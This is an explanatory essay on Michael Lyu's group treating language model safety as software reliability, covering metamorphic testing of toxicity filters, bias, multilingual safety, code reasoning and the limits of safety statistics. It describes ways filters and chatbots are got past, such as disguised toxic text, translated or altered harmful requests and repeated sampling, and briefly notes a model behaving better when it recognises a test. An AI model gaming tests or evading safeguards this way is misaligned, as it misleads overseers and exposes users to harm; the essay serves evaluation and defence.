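# Michael R. Lyu's view of language model safety as a software reliability problem

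## Lyu's position and its roots in software reliability

Michael R. Lyu is a professor of computer science and engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He works in software reliability engineering, the study of how often programs fail and how to make them fail less. In recent years Lyu and a group of doctoral students have applied its methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In their papers, a software failure can be a toxic remark, a biased judgement, or an answer that changes when the user merely rewords the question. Engineers can then search for such failures with automatic tests and repair the model to reduce them, much as they would with the software in a telephone exchange.

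Lyu does not seem to have argued for this view in any one place. The reliability theory comes from Lyu's own writing, most of it older than modern language models. The case for applying it to chatbots comes mainly from *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Lyu supervised. Lyu is the last named author on all six papers behind the thesis, so it is fair to assume broad agreement, but Wenxuan Wang wrote the general argument and Lyu may not hold every part of it.

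### A career spent on software failure

Lyu received a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles in 1988. Lyu then worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the University of Iowa and two telephone research laboratories, Bellcore and Bell Labs, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which Lyu joined in 1997. In 1990 Lyu started the International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering (ISSRE). Lyu later edited two books, *Software Fault Tolerance* (1995) and the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering* (1996). In the handbook's preface, Lyu explains that the project began because no existing book covered the whole subject.

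Lyu's early research included N-version programming. In this method, several teams independently write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote among their outputs decides the answer. The handbook's *Glossary and References* lists a 1988 paper by Avizienis, Lyu and Schütz that studied the method on flight control software written in six programming languages.

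### What reliability means

In *Chapter 1* of the handbook, Lyu defines software reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. If a program fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs without failure until time t is e^(−λt). A program that fails once every 100 hours on average therefore completes a ten-hour run without failure about 90% of the time. Real failure rates vary because engineers remove defects and users change their habits.

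The definition depends on the distinction between a fault, which is a defect inside a system, and a failure, which is wrong behaviour that users can observe. Lyu allows behaviour to be judged wrong against either the written specification or what users take the correct output to be. Nobody has a full written specification for a chatbot's answers, so the second standard is probably what lets the idea apply to language models.

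Lyu allows reliability to be measured over units other than time, such as program runs or transactions, and for a chatbot the natural unit is the reply. If one reply in a thousand were a failure and failures were independent, the chance of a thousand replies without a failure would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. But in *Software Reliability Engineering*, a 2007 survey of the field, Lyu warns that software failures do not happen independently and that their dependence is hard to model.

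An operational profile describes the "stated environment" by giving the range of inputs a system meets in real use and the probability of each. For example, a hypothetical chatbot fails on 0.1% of homework questions and 50% of medical ones. If 95% of its users ask about homework and the rest about medicine, it fails about 2.6% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, it fails about 47.5% of the time. The model is the same in both cases, so a buyer can learn very little from a reliability figure without a profile.

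How much software failures can matter is clear from a military system that Lyu works through in the handbook. The customer wanted a mean time to failure of 100 hours and an availability of 0.99. Availability is the share of time a system is ready for use:

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

Engineers who counted only hardware failures predicted a mean time to failure of 125.9 hours and an availability of 0.995, which comfortably met the requirement. Lyu then added the predicted software failures in two subsystems, at 2.52 per hour of execution each. The predicted mean time to failure dropped to 11.9 minutes and availability to 0.24.

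### Four methods for getting there

Lyu divides the work of making software reliable into four methods, which are nearly the same in the 1996 handbook and the 2007 survey. Fault prevention ("fault avoidance" in the handbook) means keeping defects out of the program as it is built, through clear specifications, disciplined design, mathematical proof or the reuse of proven components. Reuse can also introduce faults, and Lyu's example is the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket, where a critical fault in reused software went undetected in every test and caused a failure only in flight.

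Fault removal means finding and eliminating existing defects, mostly by testing and inspection. Nearly all of the work Lyu's group has done with language models is fault removal.

Fault tolerance means designing a system so that it still works when some of its parts fail. Simple forms include checks that reject illegal inputs and checkpoints to which a program can return after an error. N-version programming is a more ambitious form that uses several independently written versions of a program. The military system shows why this could help. One of its subsystems ran on three machines and needed only two of them. That protected it well against broken hardware, but all three machines ran identical software and so had the same faults. Independently written versions might not share faults. If each of three versions fails on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, at least two fail together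 on only about 0.03% of inputs.

The central question is whether the versions fail independently. In the 2007 survey, Lyu cites a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee in which some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to fail on the same ones. Littlewood and Miller suggested in 1989 that deliberately using different design methods might make failures negatively correlated. In 1996 Lyu reported that multi-version methods were widely used in industry, but in 2007 he described their effectiveness as still under active debate.

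The fourth method, forecasting, estimates how many faults remain and how often they will cause failures. An engineer sets a reliability target, draws up an operational profile, tests according to it and records each failure. The engineer then fits a statistical model to the record to estimate the current failure rate and project it forward. If the projection misses the target, testing continues. In sample data from the handbook, a program fails 24 times in 72 hours of testing, including four times in the first eight hours and once in the last eight. Lyu acknowledged in 2007 that testers "seldom follow the operational profile" and spend more of their time trying to break the software than using it normally.

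### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

Every test needs a test oracle, a way to determine whether an output is correct. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a calculator. For many other programs, the correct answer is unknown or impractical to obtain, which testers call the oracle problem.

Metamorphic testing avoids this problem. Wang explains it with a program that computes the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of some number x, but sin(π − x) always equals sin x. So the tester runs the program on both x and π − x and compares the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, which the tester can detect without knowing either correct value. The equation is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input is changed in a known way. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it,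 since a program that returned zero for every input would also pass.

The same method works on sentences. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies from outside Lyu's group, uses the example of a system f that labels a sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Let x₁ be "The movie is good" and x₂ be "The movie is excellent". The relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂), so a system that labels the two differently has failed, whichever label was right. A paraphrase should also get the same label as the original sentence.

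Unlike the sine relation, which is a theorem, the sentence relation rests on a judgement about English. "Excellent" is stronger praise than "good", but that does not matter for a system with only three labels. For a system that awards one to five stars, the relation would fail.

The oracle problem, deciding whether a program's output is correct, is unusually hard for language models. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model can give different replies to the same question, that many questions have several acceptable answers, and that developers often state what they want only in broad terms such as "helpful" or "harmless". Wang adds that a chatbot accepts any sentence, which makes it hard to generate tests that cover the possible inputs systematically.

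### The argument of Wang's thesis

Wang starts from the two usual ways of checking a language model, one of which is manual testing. OpenAI recruited outside experts who examined GPT-4 for six months before its release, and Meta spent several months on testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) for Llama 2. Wang accepts that manual testing is the more accurate method, but it takes a lot of expert time, which limits how much anyone can check.

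The other is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring models. Benchmarks are easy to run and repeat. Their weakness is contamination. Once the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Wang also complains that most existing benchmarks cover tasks from before the chatbot era, such as translation.

Wang proposes borrowing automatic test generation from software engineering. An algorithm generates new test cases on every run, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak, and widening the test takes little effort.

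I think this argument is mostly right, with some qualifications.

Wang claims that automatic methods need no human effort, yet the thesis's test for social bias uses datasets that people annotated by hand. Two of the thesis's six frameworks are fixed benchmarks, which remain open to contamination. Wang defends them because they cover neglected topics. Generating new test cases prevents contamination only while developers do not train on the generator's output. Wang reports that training or prompting with generated cases can improve a model, so developers have some reason to train on them.

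Testing also requires a standard. Wang concedes that a good language model is hard to specify, and settles for a minimum that people can agree on, which is that a model "should not be incorrect, toxic, and biased". A correct model's output agrees with facts and established knowledge. A non-toxic model produces no abusive, offensive or otherwise inappropriate content, and a fair one does not discriminate based on attributes such as race, gender or age. Wang takes these three criteria from an existing taxonomy of the ethical and social risks of language models, and notes that developers also discuss them in their own documents.

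This is a thin specification because it lists only things to avoid, so a model that refused every question would satisfy it. People may also agree only on the words, since they differ over what is toxic or biased, and Wang accepts in the chapter on culture that questions of value have no standard answer. But a tester can recognise a slur or a wrong date as a failure without a full theory of good behaviour, so this minimum is enough to start finding failures.

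Wang uses "reliability" more loosely than Lyu does. In the thesis's review of earlier work, Wang uses the word as a heading for factuality, robustness, safety, ethics and bias, without specifying a probability, period or environment. The thesis's emphasis on testing was at least partly practical, since Wang attributes it to limited computing resources and names better training methods as future work.

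### What Lyu has said about AI

Lyu's own statements are mostly about software development. The abstract for his 2018 keynote, *AI Techniques in Software Engineering Paradigm*, presents AI as a tool that could complete engineers' code, advise them on what to log and predict where the bugs were. The abstract does not discuss risks from AI.

By 2024 the concern had become whether anyone should trust the tool's output. In *Automatic Programming*, Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) ask when programmers can trust machine-written code enough to merge it into their own. (The five authors appear in alphabetical order, and the corresponding author is Abhik Roychoudhury, so the paper is weak evidence of Lyu's individual opinion.) They worry about correctness, security and privacy, and about who takes the blame when a project containing generated code fails. They compare such a failure to an application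 that stops working after an operating system update. The operating system may work correctly, and the failure may come from a mismatch between the assumptions behind each piece of software.

Their remedy is again fault removal. An automatic repair tool would fix the generated code and supply evidence for trusting it, such as a record of passing carefully chosen tests. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the known problem that a repaired program can pass the tests it was given and fail others.

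Lyu's 2024 research fellowship has the same focus. The Chinese University of Hong Kong describes a project on evaluating, exploring and applying language models for code, with the aim of "minimising development costs and maximising reliability". The description does not mention toxic or biased text, or dangers from AI in general. Lyu's stated interests do include "SE for AI", software engineering applied to AI systems, which covers the language model tests. Web searches in English and Chinese found no talk or interview from 2025 or 2026 in which Lyu discusses AI safety, so the papers written with students are the best evidence of how Lyu would approach it.

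## How the group tests for harmful, biased and unstable answers

Four tools from Lyu's group show the approach in practice. MTTM tests the filters that screen out toxic text. BiasAsker looks for prejudice about social groups, XSafety compares chatbot safety across languages, and CodeCrash checks whether adding clutter to a program stops a model from following it. Lyu is the last author on all four papers.

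Each tool starts from a set of inputs, changes or combines them, and uses a test oracle to count the failures. With every tool except BiasAsker, the researchers also tried to fix the failures. MTTM, BiasAsker and XSafety date from 2023, and newer systems have replaced most of the ones they tested, so their failure rates are now mostly of historical interest. The method has since spread. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models.

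### Toxic text in disguise

A content filter labels messages as toxic or harmless. Social networks apply filters to users' posts, and Wang's thesis also treats them as a safeguard for language models. People trying to evade a filter often disguise toxic messages in ways that human readers still understand. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) based the tests in *MTTM* on this practice. Their metamorphic relation is that a toxic text stays toxic after a change that keeps its meaning, so a filter that flags the original should also flag the disguised version.

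The researchers began with a pilot study to learn which disguises people use, collecting 2,000 messages in English and Chinese from sources such as Twitter and the shopping site Taobao. Three annotators judged 1,476 messages toxic and concluded that the writers had deliberately disguised 121 of those. The researchers found eleven kinds of change in the 121 messages and made each into a metamorphic relation. Six alter single characters, four alter whole words, and one alters the text around the toxic sentence.

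Disguising a toxic message can make it harmless or unreadable, and letting such a message through the filter would not be an error. Two annotators therefore checked 1,100 generated messages, 100 for each kind of change. On a scale from 1 to 5, the messages averaged 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for resembling something a real user might write.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues disguised toxic texts that a filter already caught and measured the share that then got through, called the error finding rate. It reached 83.9% for Google's Perspective, 82.5% for Huawei Cloud and 51% for Baidu AI Cloud (though one Baidu result in the paper is 52.2%). Two academic models did worse, with a top rate of 91.2%.

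These figures are the worst results for any one disguise and type of content. All the systems withstood one of the eleven disguises completely, and the Baidu and Huawei filters also withstood another, probably because they clean up the text before classifying it. An operational profile would give a more typical figure, and the pilot study provides a basis for one because it recorded how often each disguise appeared. Weighting the rates for abusive text by those frequencies gives about 61% for Google, 60% for Huawei and 22% for Baidu. The profile is uncertain because it is based on only 121 messages.

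The error finding rate also leaves out toxic texts that a filter misses even when they are undisguised. Baidu's filter caught only 280 of 1,000 unaltered spam messages, and Huawei's caught 288.

Wang and colleagues repaired a filter by retraining it on test cases it had failed. They had no access to the internals of the commercial filters, so they used their own abuse detector, based on the language model BERT. They took 300 disguised messages that had fooled it, labelled them toxic, added them to its training data and trained it again. Its error finding rates, which had ranged from 12.0% to 81.4%, fell to 5.9% or less, while its accuracy on ordinary messages fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%.

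That is a large gain for 300 examples. But MTTM generated both the training examples and the messages in the final test, so the result is weak evidence about disguises that MTTM cannot produce. Wang and colleagues expect people to invent new disguises and suggest repeating the whole cycle when that happens.

Two successors extend the method to images. OASIS places toxic text inside pictures, and DUO spreads toxic meaning across a combination of media.

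*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar relation to chatbots. The researchers altered 97 harmful requests in seven ways and looked for cases in which a model refused the original but complied with the altered version. The two models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each refused more than 95% of the original requests. The researchers then put 1,836 altered requests to both models. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. In the other 293 cases, the altered request had lost its harmful intent, the model had not really complied, or both. The reviewers looked only at flagged cases, so they may have missed some failures. The results can't be compared directly with MTTM's, because refusing a request is a different task from labelling a message. Still, confirmed failures were rare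 in this test, while the filters of 2023 failed most of the time on some disguises.

### Bias towards social groups

A chatbot can express a prejudice without using offensive words. If a user asks which of two races is more stupid and the chatbot replies "Race A, no doubt", a toxicity detector that checks only the reply has no offensive words to detect. *BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore evaluates each answer together with its question.

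They assembled 841 social groups from three existing datasets and took a list of "biased properties", such as being poor or violent, from annotated social media posts. The list has 8,110 entries in the paper but 5,021 in Wang's thesis. The difference equals the 3,089 entries under "Discard" in the paper's table, such as "are ok", so 5,021 is probably the number of usable properties.

BiasAsker combines every group with every property and turns the combinations into questions, so it can test for prejudices that nobody has posted online. If the data contain a claim that one group has weird names, the tool can ask the same about every other group. The researchers also wrote an opposite for each property, because chatbots often deflect insulting questions. Microsoft's Xiaobing, for example, showed no bias when asked which group was "more stupid", but did when asked which was "smarter".

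The tool measures two kinds of bias. Absolute bias means that a system directly places one group above another. For example, it might agree that young people are smarter than old people, choose one group as the smarter, or give reasons for the claim. The absolute bias rate is the share of questions testing for this bias that get a biased answer.

Relative bias means that a system treats groups differently when questions mention them separately. For each group, BiasAsker computes a preference rate, which is the share of questions about the group that the system answers favourably. The relative bias rate is the variance of these preference rates:

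relative bias rate = average over all groups of (preference rate − mean preference rate)²

In an example from the paper, ChatGPT answered three questions about whether short people are smart and the same three about tall people. It affirmed one of the questions about short people, explaining that they "have to use their brains more", and none of those about tall people. The preference rates are therefore 1/3 and 0, with a mean of 1/6, and the variance is

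((1/3 − 1/6)² + (0 − 1/6)²) / 2 = 1/36 ≈ 0.028

Wan and colleagues multiply their scores by 100, so they would report this one as 2.8. If ChatGPT had declined that one question too, the score would have been zero, so a useful measurement needs many more questions.

Pairing every group with every property on the full lists would give more than four million combinations. Wan and colleagues used 35 groups and 84 properties for the six systems they could query automatically, which still made about 30,000 questions. They typed 1,800 questions by hand into each of the other four, including ChatGPT. The oracle compares each reply with lists of typical phrases, including 64 ways of saying yes. It was right on 93% of 2,600 replies that two of the authors had labelled.

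GPT-3 gave a biased answer to 25.0% of the questions about absolute bias, and ChatGPT to 2.7%. The average over the ten systems was about 20%. The paper's headline figure, 32.83%, is for the worst system, Jovi, an assistant on Vivo phones. That figure looks doubtful because Wan and colleagues also report rates for seven attributes, such as age and religion, and Jovi's rate is below 32.5% on every one. An overall rate cannot be higher than all of its parts unless it covers questions that the breakdown leaves out.

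A system can do badly on absolute bias and well on relative bias. GPT-3 had high absolute bias, but its relative bias score was only 0.32, lower than ChatGPT's 0.85. A chatbot that agreed with every compliment about everyone would score zero on relative bias. ChatGPT favoured transgender people and old people most, and it generally favoured groups that other systems tended to disfavour. Wan and colleagues suggest that its training against common prejudices may be the reason.

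BiasAsker has no repair step, but a newer framework from outside the group combines testing with a method for reducing bias. The framework, which Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) present in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, uses six relations to reword questions that invite bias into less direct forms with the same meaning.

### The same question in ten languages

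Most safety training is in English, so a chatbot that refuses a request in English may grant it in another language. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built the XSafety benchmark to measure this difference. It has 200 prompts for each of 14 safety issues, including insults, crime, mental health and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Most prompts come from a Chinese benchmark, and the researchers removed those specific to China.

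The transformation is translating the prompts, which software did first and professional translators then corrected in two rounds. This produced the same 2,800 prompts in ten languages. The implied metamorphic relation is that translating a question should not make the answer less safe. For most prompts, the oracle was ChatGPT itself, which read an English translation of each reply and judged whether it was safe.

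The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from four models. A dash means that the model did not support the language.

| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| Chinese | 8.1 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| Spanish | 8.5 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| Arabic | 9.2 | 17.4 | – | 56.6 |
| Russian | 12.5 | 14.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| French | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
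| German | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| Hindi | 18.3 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Japanese | 21.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
| Bengali | 37.4 | 21.9 | – | 81.6 |

Every model was safest in English. Wang and colleagues link the worst results to languages that are rare in training data, which fits Bengali and Hindi. The pattern does not always hold, however. ChatGPT gave fewer unsafe answers in Arabic than in French, although Arabic made up only 0.03% of the training data of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and French made up 1.82%.

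These rates depend on ChatGPT's judgements, so Wang and colleagues had human annotators review 1,400 replies, and ChatGPT was right on 88.5% of them. They also tried GPT-4, a more advanced model, as the judge and sampled 100 replies on which the two models disagreed. Human annotators agreed with ChatGPT in 76 cases and with GPT-4 in 24. GPT-4's main error was marking safe answers as unsafe, which it did 70 times. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it doesn't measure either model's overall accuracy.

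In a larger check, humans labeled 4,000 replies from ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 in eight languages. They rated 2.3% of ChatGPT's English replies unsafe, compared with an average of 8.5% in the other seven languages. This confirmed the gap the automatic judge had found for ChatGPT, though the judge's figures of 2.0% and 10.4% overstated it.

To make ChatGPT's non-English answers safer, Wang and colleagues used a prompt that told it to "think in English" before answering in the user's language. They tested the prompt on three of the 14 safety issues in four languages. The average share of unsafe answers fell by 42%, from 16.8% to 9.7%. It fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian, from 15.2% to 7.7% in Chinese and from 15.4% to 8.1% in French, but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. Unlike retraining, a prompt leaves the underlying fault in the model, and Wang and colleagues accept that theirs does not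 solve the problem.

Later work suggests that the gap between languages persists. In a systematic review, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) warn that safety mechanisms may not carry over well from English. According to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, Welo Data tested ten leading models in 79 languages and found that their protections did not transfer reliably. The company sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

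Newer benchmarks also cover the subject, including LinguaSafe, by Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025). LLMSafetyChoice is closer to the approach of Lyu's group, although it comes from other researchers. Xing, Huang and Zhao (2026) present it in *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing*. It is multilingual and uses seven metamorphic relations to test whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent when the prompt changes in controlled ways.

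### Code with misleading comments

An answer can be unreliable without being harmful. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model still reasons correctly about a program after changes that don't affect the program's behaviour. In the main task, the model reads a short program and an input and predicts the output. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 use programs that a language model wrote and 479 use solutions that people submitted to the programming site LeetCode.

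Some of the changes clutter the code by replacing meaningful names with generic ones, rewriting conditions in a roundabout form or adding code that never runs. Others insert false statements in English, as comments, printed messages or hints about the answer. The researchers run every altered program to confirm that it still works correctly. This makes the oracle much more reliable than those of the other three tools, because running the program gives the right answer and nobody has to judge what counts as toxic or biased.

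The final version of *CodeCrash* reports that the changes reduced accuracy by a relative 23.2% on average across 17 models. GPT-4o, for instance, answered 68.8% of the questions correctly with clean code and about 55% with all the kinds of clutter combined, a relative drop of 20%. False comments alone lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, almost as much as all the clutter together (14.0), even though comments don't affect what a program does.

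In a reverse task, the models had to find an input that would produce a given output, and false comments slightly raised their average score. Many inputs can be correct in this task, and Lam and colleagues found that the comments sometimes pointed models to a shortcut. A tester who looked only for falling scores would have missed the comments' influence on the answers.

The fixes were again prompts. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average drop to 13.8%. An instruction to ignore comments barely helped by itself, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on LeetCode questions with false comments from 45.7% to 45.9%. It worked better with step-by-step reasoning, raising DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below its 92.1% on clean code.

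Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. All three scored above 93% on clean code and lost little when the code was only cluttered. With false hints on the LeetCode questions, DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.6 percentage points, while o3-mini lost 19.6 at its low reasoning setting and 28.4 at its high one, so extra reasoning made it easier to mislead. QwQ-32B lost only about one point, but on four of the 479 questions it fell into a loop of doubting and rechecking its work. In one of these, it had already found the correct output when the false hint started the loop, and it ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

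## What the test results can and cannot establish

The figures from these tests depend on each altered input still meaning what the tester thinks it means, and on the oracle judging the answer correctly. Researchers have checked both assumptions, and each fails often enough to change the results.

### False alarms

A tool that swaps words in a sentence can change the sentence's meaning. One tool changed a line from a film review, "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork", to "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork". The tool kept the label "negative", so a program that correctly answered "positive" would have counted as failing.

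Lyu's group measured how common these false alarms are. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, used four existing techniques to generate 8,000 test cases for programs that classify text. The programs gave an unexpected answer on 3,262 of them, or 41%. The researchers then asked people to label 500 of these apparent errors. In 44% of cases, people disagreed with the label the test expected, which made the error a false alarm.

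If that share holds for all 3,262, the programs really failed on about 1,830 tests, or 23%. (The paper gives the number of real errors as 1,435, but that is 44% of 3,262 and so appears to be the number of false alarms.) The 23% is rough, partly because nobody checked the tests that the programs passed. In some of those, the meaning may have changed while the program kept giving the old label, which would be a real failure.

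In response, the group built AEON, a tool that scores each test in two ways. It compares the original and altered sentences, giving extra weight to the few words around each change, because one new word barely affects a comparison of whole sentences. It also hides each word in turn and uses a language model to estimate how probable that word is in its place, which helps detect unnatural sentences. After filtering with AEON, 26.2% of the remaining alarms were false, down from 44%.

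False alarms matter for repair as well as measurement, because a model retrained on them learns wrong labels. The problem persists with newer systems. In the chatbot tests by Moshood and colleagues, human reviewers rejected most of the reported failures.

### Judges, datasets and set-up

Safety scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the model, such as the number of test prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common safety datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so another attack that scored 55% might be no better.

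They also ran one automatic attack on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under several reasonable set-ups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with small changes to the prompt format, the characters allowed in the attack and the precision of the model's arithmetic. It was 47% without a system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The researchers also compared two popular automatic judges on 5.27 million replies, and the attack success rates based on their verdicts differed by up to 25% for some attacks.

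In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six automatic judges with human annotators. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into parts and scores how well the reply answers each one. It agreed with the annotators on 92.3% of 400 replies. On a harder set of 330 replies, none of them an outright refusal, the JailbreakBench judge agreed with the annotators 85.5% of the time, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge labeled 85 attacks successful, of which the annotators accepted 55, and missed another 18 successful attacks.

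Beyer and colleagues warn that false positives also add up when an attacker can retry. JADES wrongly labeled 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set as successful. At that rate, 20 independent attempts on a model that never complies would produce at least one reported success about 70% of the time.

An oracle that checks results by running code can have faults too. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited tests in which AI agents carry out tasks that change a database. To find the right result, the scoring function ran the reference solution on the same database and never undid the changes. Chen's test program read the database afterwards, so it often graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting this across 4,320 runs reduced the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first. The benchmark's own runner does not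 have this problem, because it never rereads the database.

Testing is still useful. Beyer and colleagues accept that a small dataset can reveal a large effect, and that machine learning has progressed despite flawed metrics. The gap between English and other languages in XSafety is one such large effect, and it remained when human annotators checked the results. A difference of a few points between two chatbots is much less reliable.

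A test can also give a precise score and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

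### When a biased answer is a defect

Disagreement over definitions is a particular problem in tests for bias. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. Diversity that would be welcome in a picture of doctors made these pictures historically inaccurate.

Lyu is the last author of *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on this problem. Its benchmark, *Fact-or-Fair* (also the paper's earlier title), uses 19 statistics about the United States, such as poverty, crime and diabetes rates, for two types of question. Objective questions ask which group has the highest or lowest rate, and the model should give the true answer. Subjective questions describe a situation, such as a security guard deciding which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. The researchers want the model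 to pick evenly across groups on subjective questions, because a group average does not show what an individual did.

They also proved that no model can do both on the same question. Suppose a question has k possible answers and the model gives the true one with frequency a. The researchers measure evenness by entropy, scaled so that 1 means all groups come up equally often and 0 means the model always names the same one. The highest evenness the model can reach is

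−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With two options, a model that is 90% accurate can score at most 0.47 on evenness, and a perfectly accurate model scores zero. This trade-off follows from the definitions of the two measures. It does not mean that truth and fairness conflict in general, since a model can name the correct group when asked for a statistic and choose evenly when asked about individuals.

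The six language models tested came close to that on questions about gender. GPT-4o, for example, correctly answered 95.6% of the objective questions about gender, but only 54.6% of those about race. All six models scored above 97 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective questions. However, the fairness score is lenient, since a model that named the same group as both the highest and the lowest on everything would get full marks.

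Giving the models the real statistics first made their choices among groups less even. GPT-4o then picked someone from the racial group with the highest rate 49.6% of the time, compared with 25% for an even choice. The researchers count this as a cognitive error. That classification seems right when a security guard is looking for a thief, but less clearly right when a doctor is deciding whom to screen for diabetes.

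The group's own tools can score the same answer differently. If a chatbot says that one group is poorer than another, BiasAsker counts the answer as absolute bias, while Fact-or-Fair could count it as correct. Testing cannot settle which standard to apply, because that is a choice about values. Beyer and colleagues similarly argue that no definition of harm is universally valid, so researchers should measure how hard it is to push a model away from its developer's intentions.

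### From error rates to failure rates

Testers choose inputs that are likely to cause errors, so even a valid error finding rate is not the failure rate that users experience. In MTTM's pilot study, about 8% of the toxic messages were disguised. A filter that misses 60% of disguised messages would miss about 5% of all toxic messages because of disguise. The 60% figure is still useful as a measure of how poorly the filter handles disguised messages.

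To estimate a failure rate in use, a tester has to draw inputs from the operational profile. Suppose a chatbot fails on an unknown share p of queries, and n queries drawn independently from the profile all pass. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely, which leaves

(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05, so p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

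The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, p could still be as high as 0.0003.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each sent only one query a week, even a failure rate of 0.0003 would mean 360,000 failures a week. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower. To bring the limit below 1,000 failures a week, the tester would need about 3.6 million tests with no failures. One failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the limit on p to about 0.00047.

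The result is weaker still if the judge misses some failures. JailbreakBench caught about 75% of the successful attacks in Mu's harder set. If a judge catches only 75% of failures, then after 10,000 tests with no detected failures, p could still be as high as about 0.0004, or 480,000 failures a week.

Engineers of safety-critical systems have long known about this limit. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. By the same reasoning, showing through testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the level of reliability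 such software needs.

The bound also treats all failures alike. Rabanser and colleagues object that an average success rate doesn't distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity of the violation. They exclude the result from their overall reliability score so that good average behaviour cannot hide a rare disaster. Across 15 models, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

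### Attackers and changing use

The bound assumes independent tests, but generated tests are often near copies of each other. BiasAsker's 30,000 questions all recombine the same few groups and properties, so they carry much less information than 30,000 separate conversations would.

Conclusions from the tests also depend on future queries resembling the tested ones, so they no longer hold once people start using the chatbot differently. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use.

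Attackers break this assumption deliberately. At a failure rate of 0.0003, someone who tries 10,000 random queries has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and a real attacker will do better than random. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can repeat it or share it, and the failure rate on that prompt may be close to 100%. Beyer and colleagues report that attackers can often get past a leading model's safeguards just by sampling many replies to the same harmful request. Many tests miss this because they use only the model's most probable reply.

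The operational profile is a reasonable basis for a reliability claim about ordinary users, as long as testers keep it up to date. It provides very little evidence about safety against attackers, because their success depends on whether any failing input exists and how hard it is to find.

### Can redundancy catch what testing misses?

Reliability engineers' reply to all this is fault tolerance, which for language models could mean several models or agents that check each other's work.

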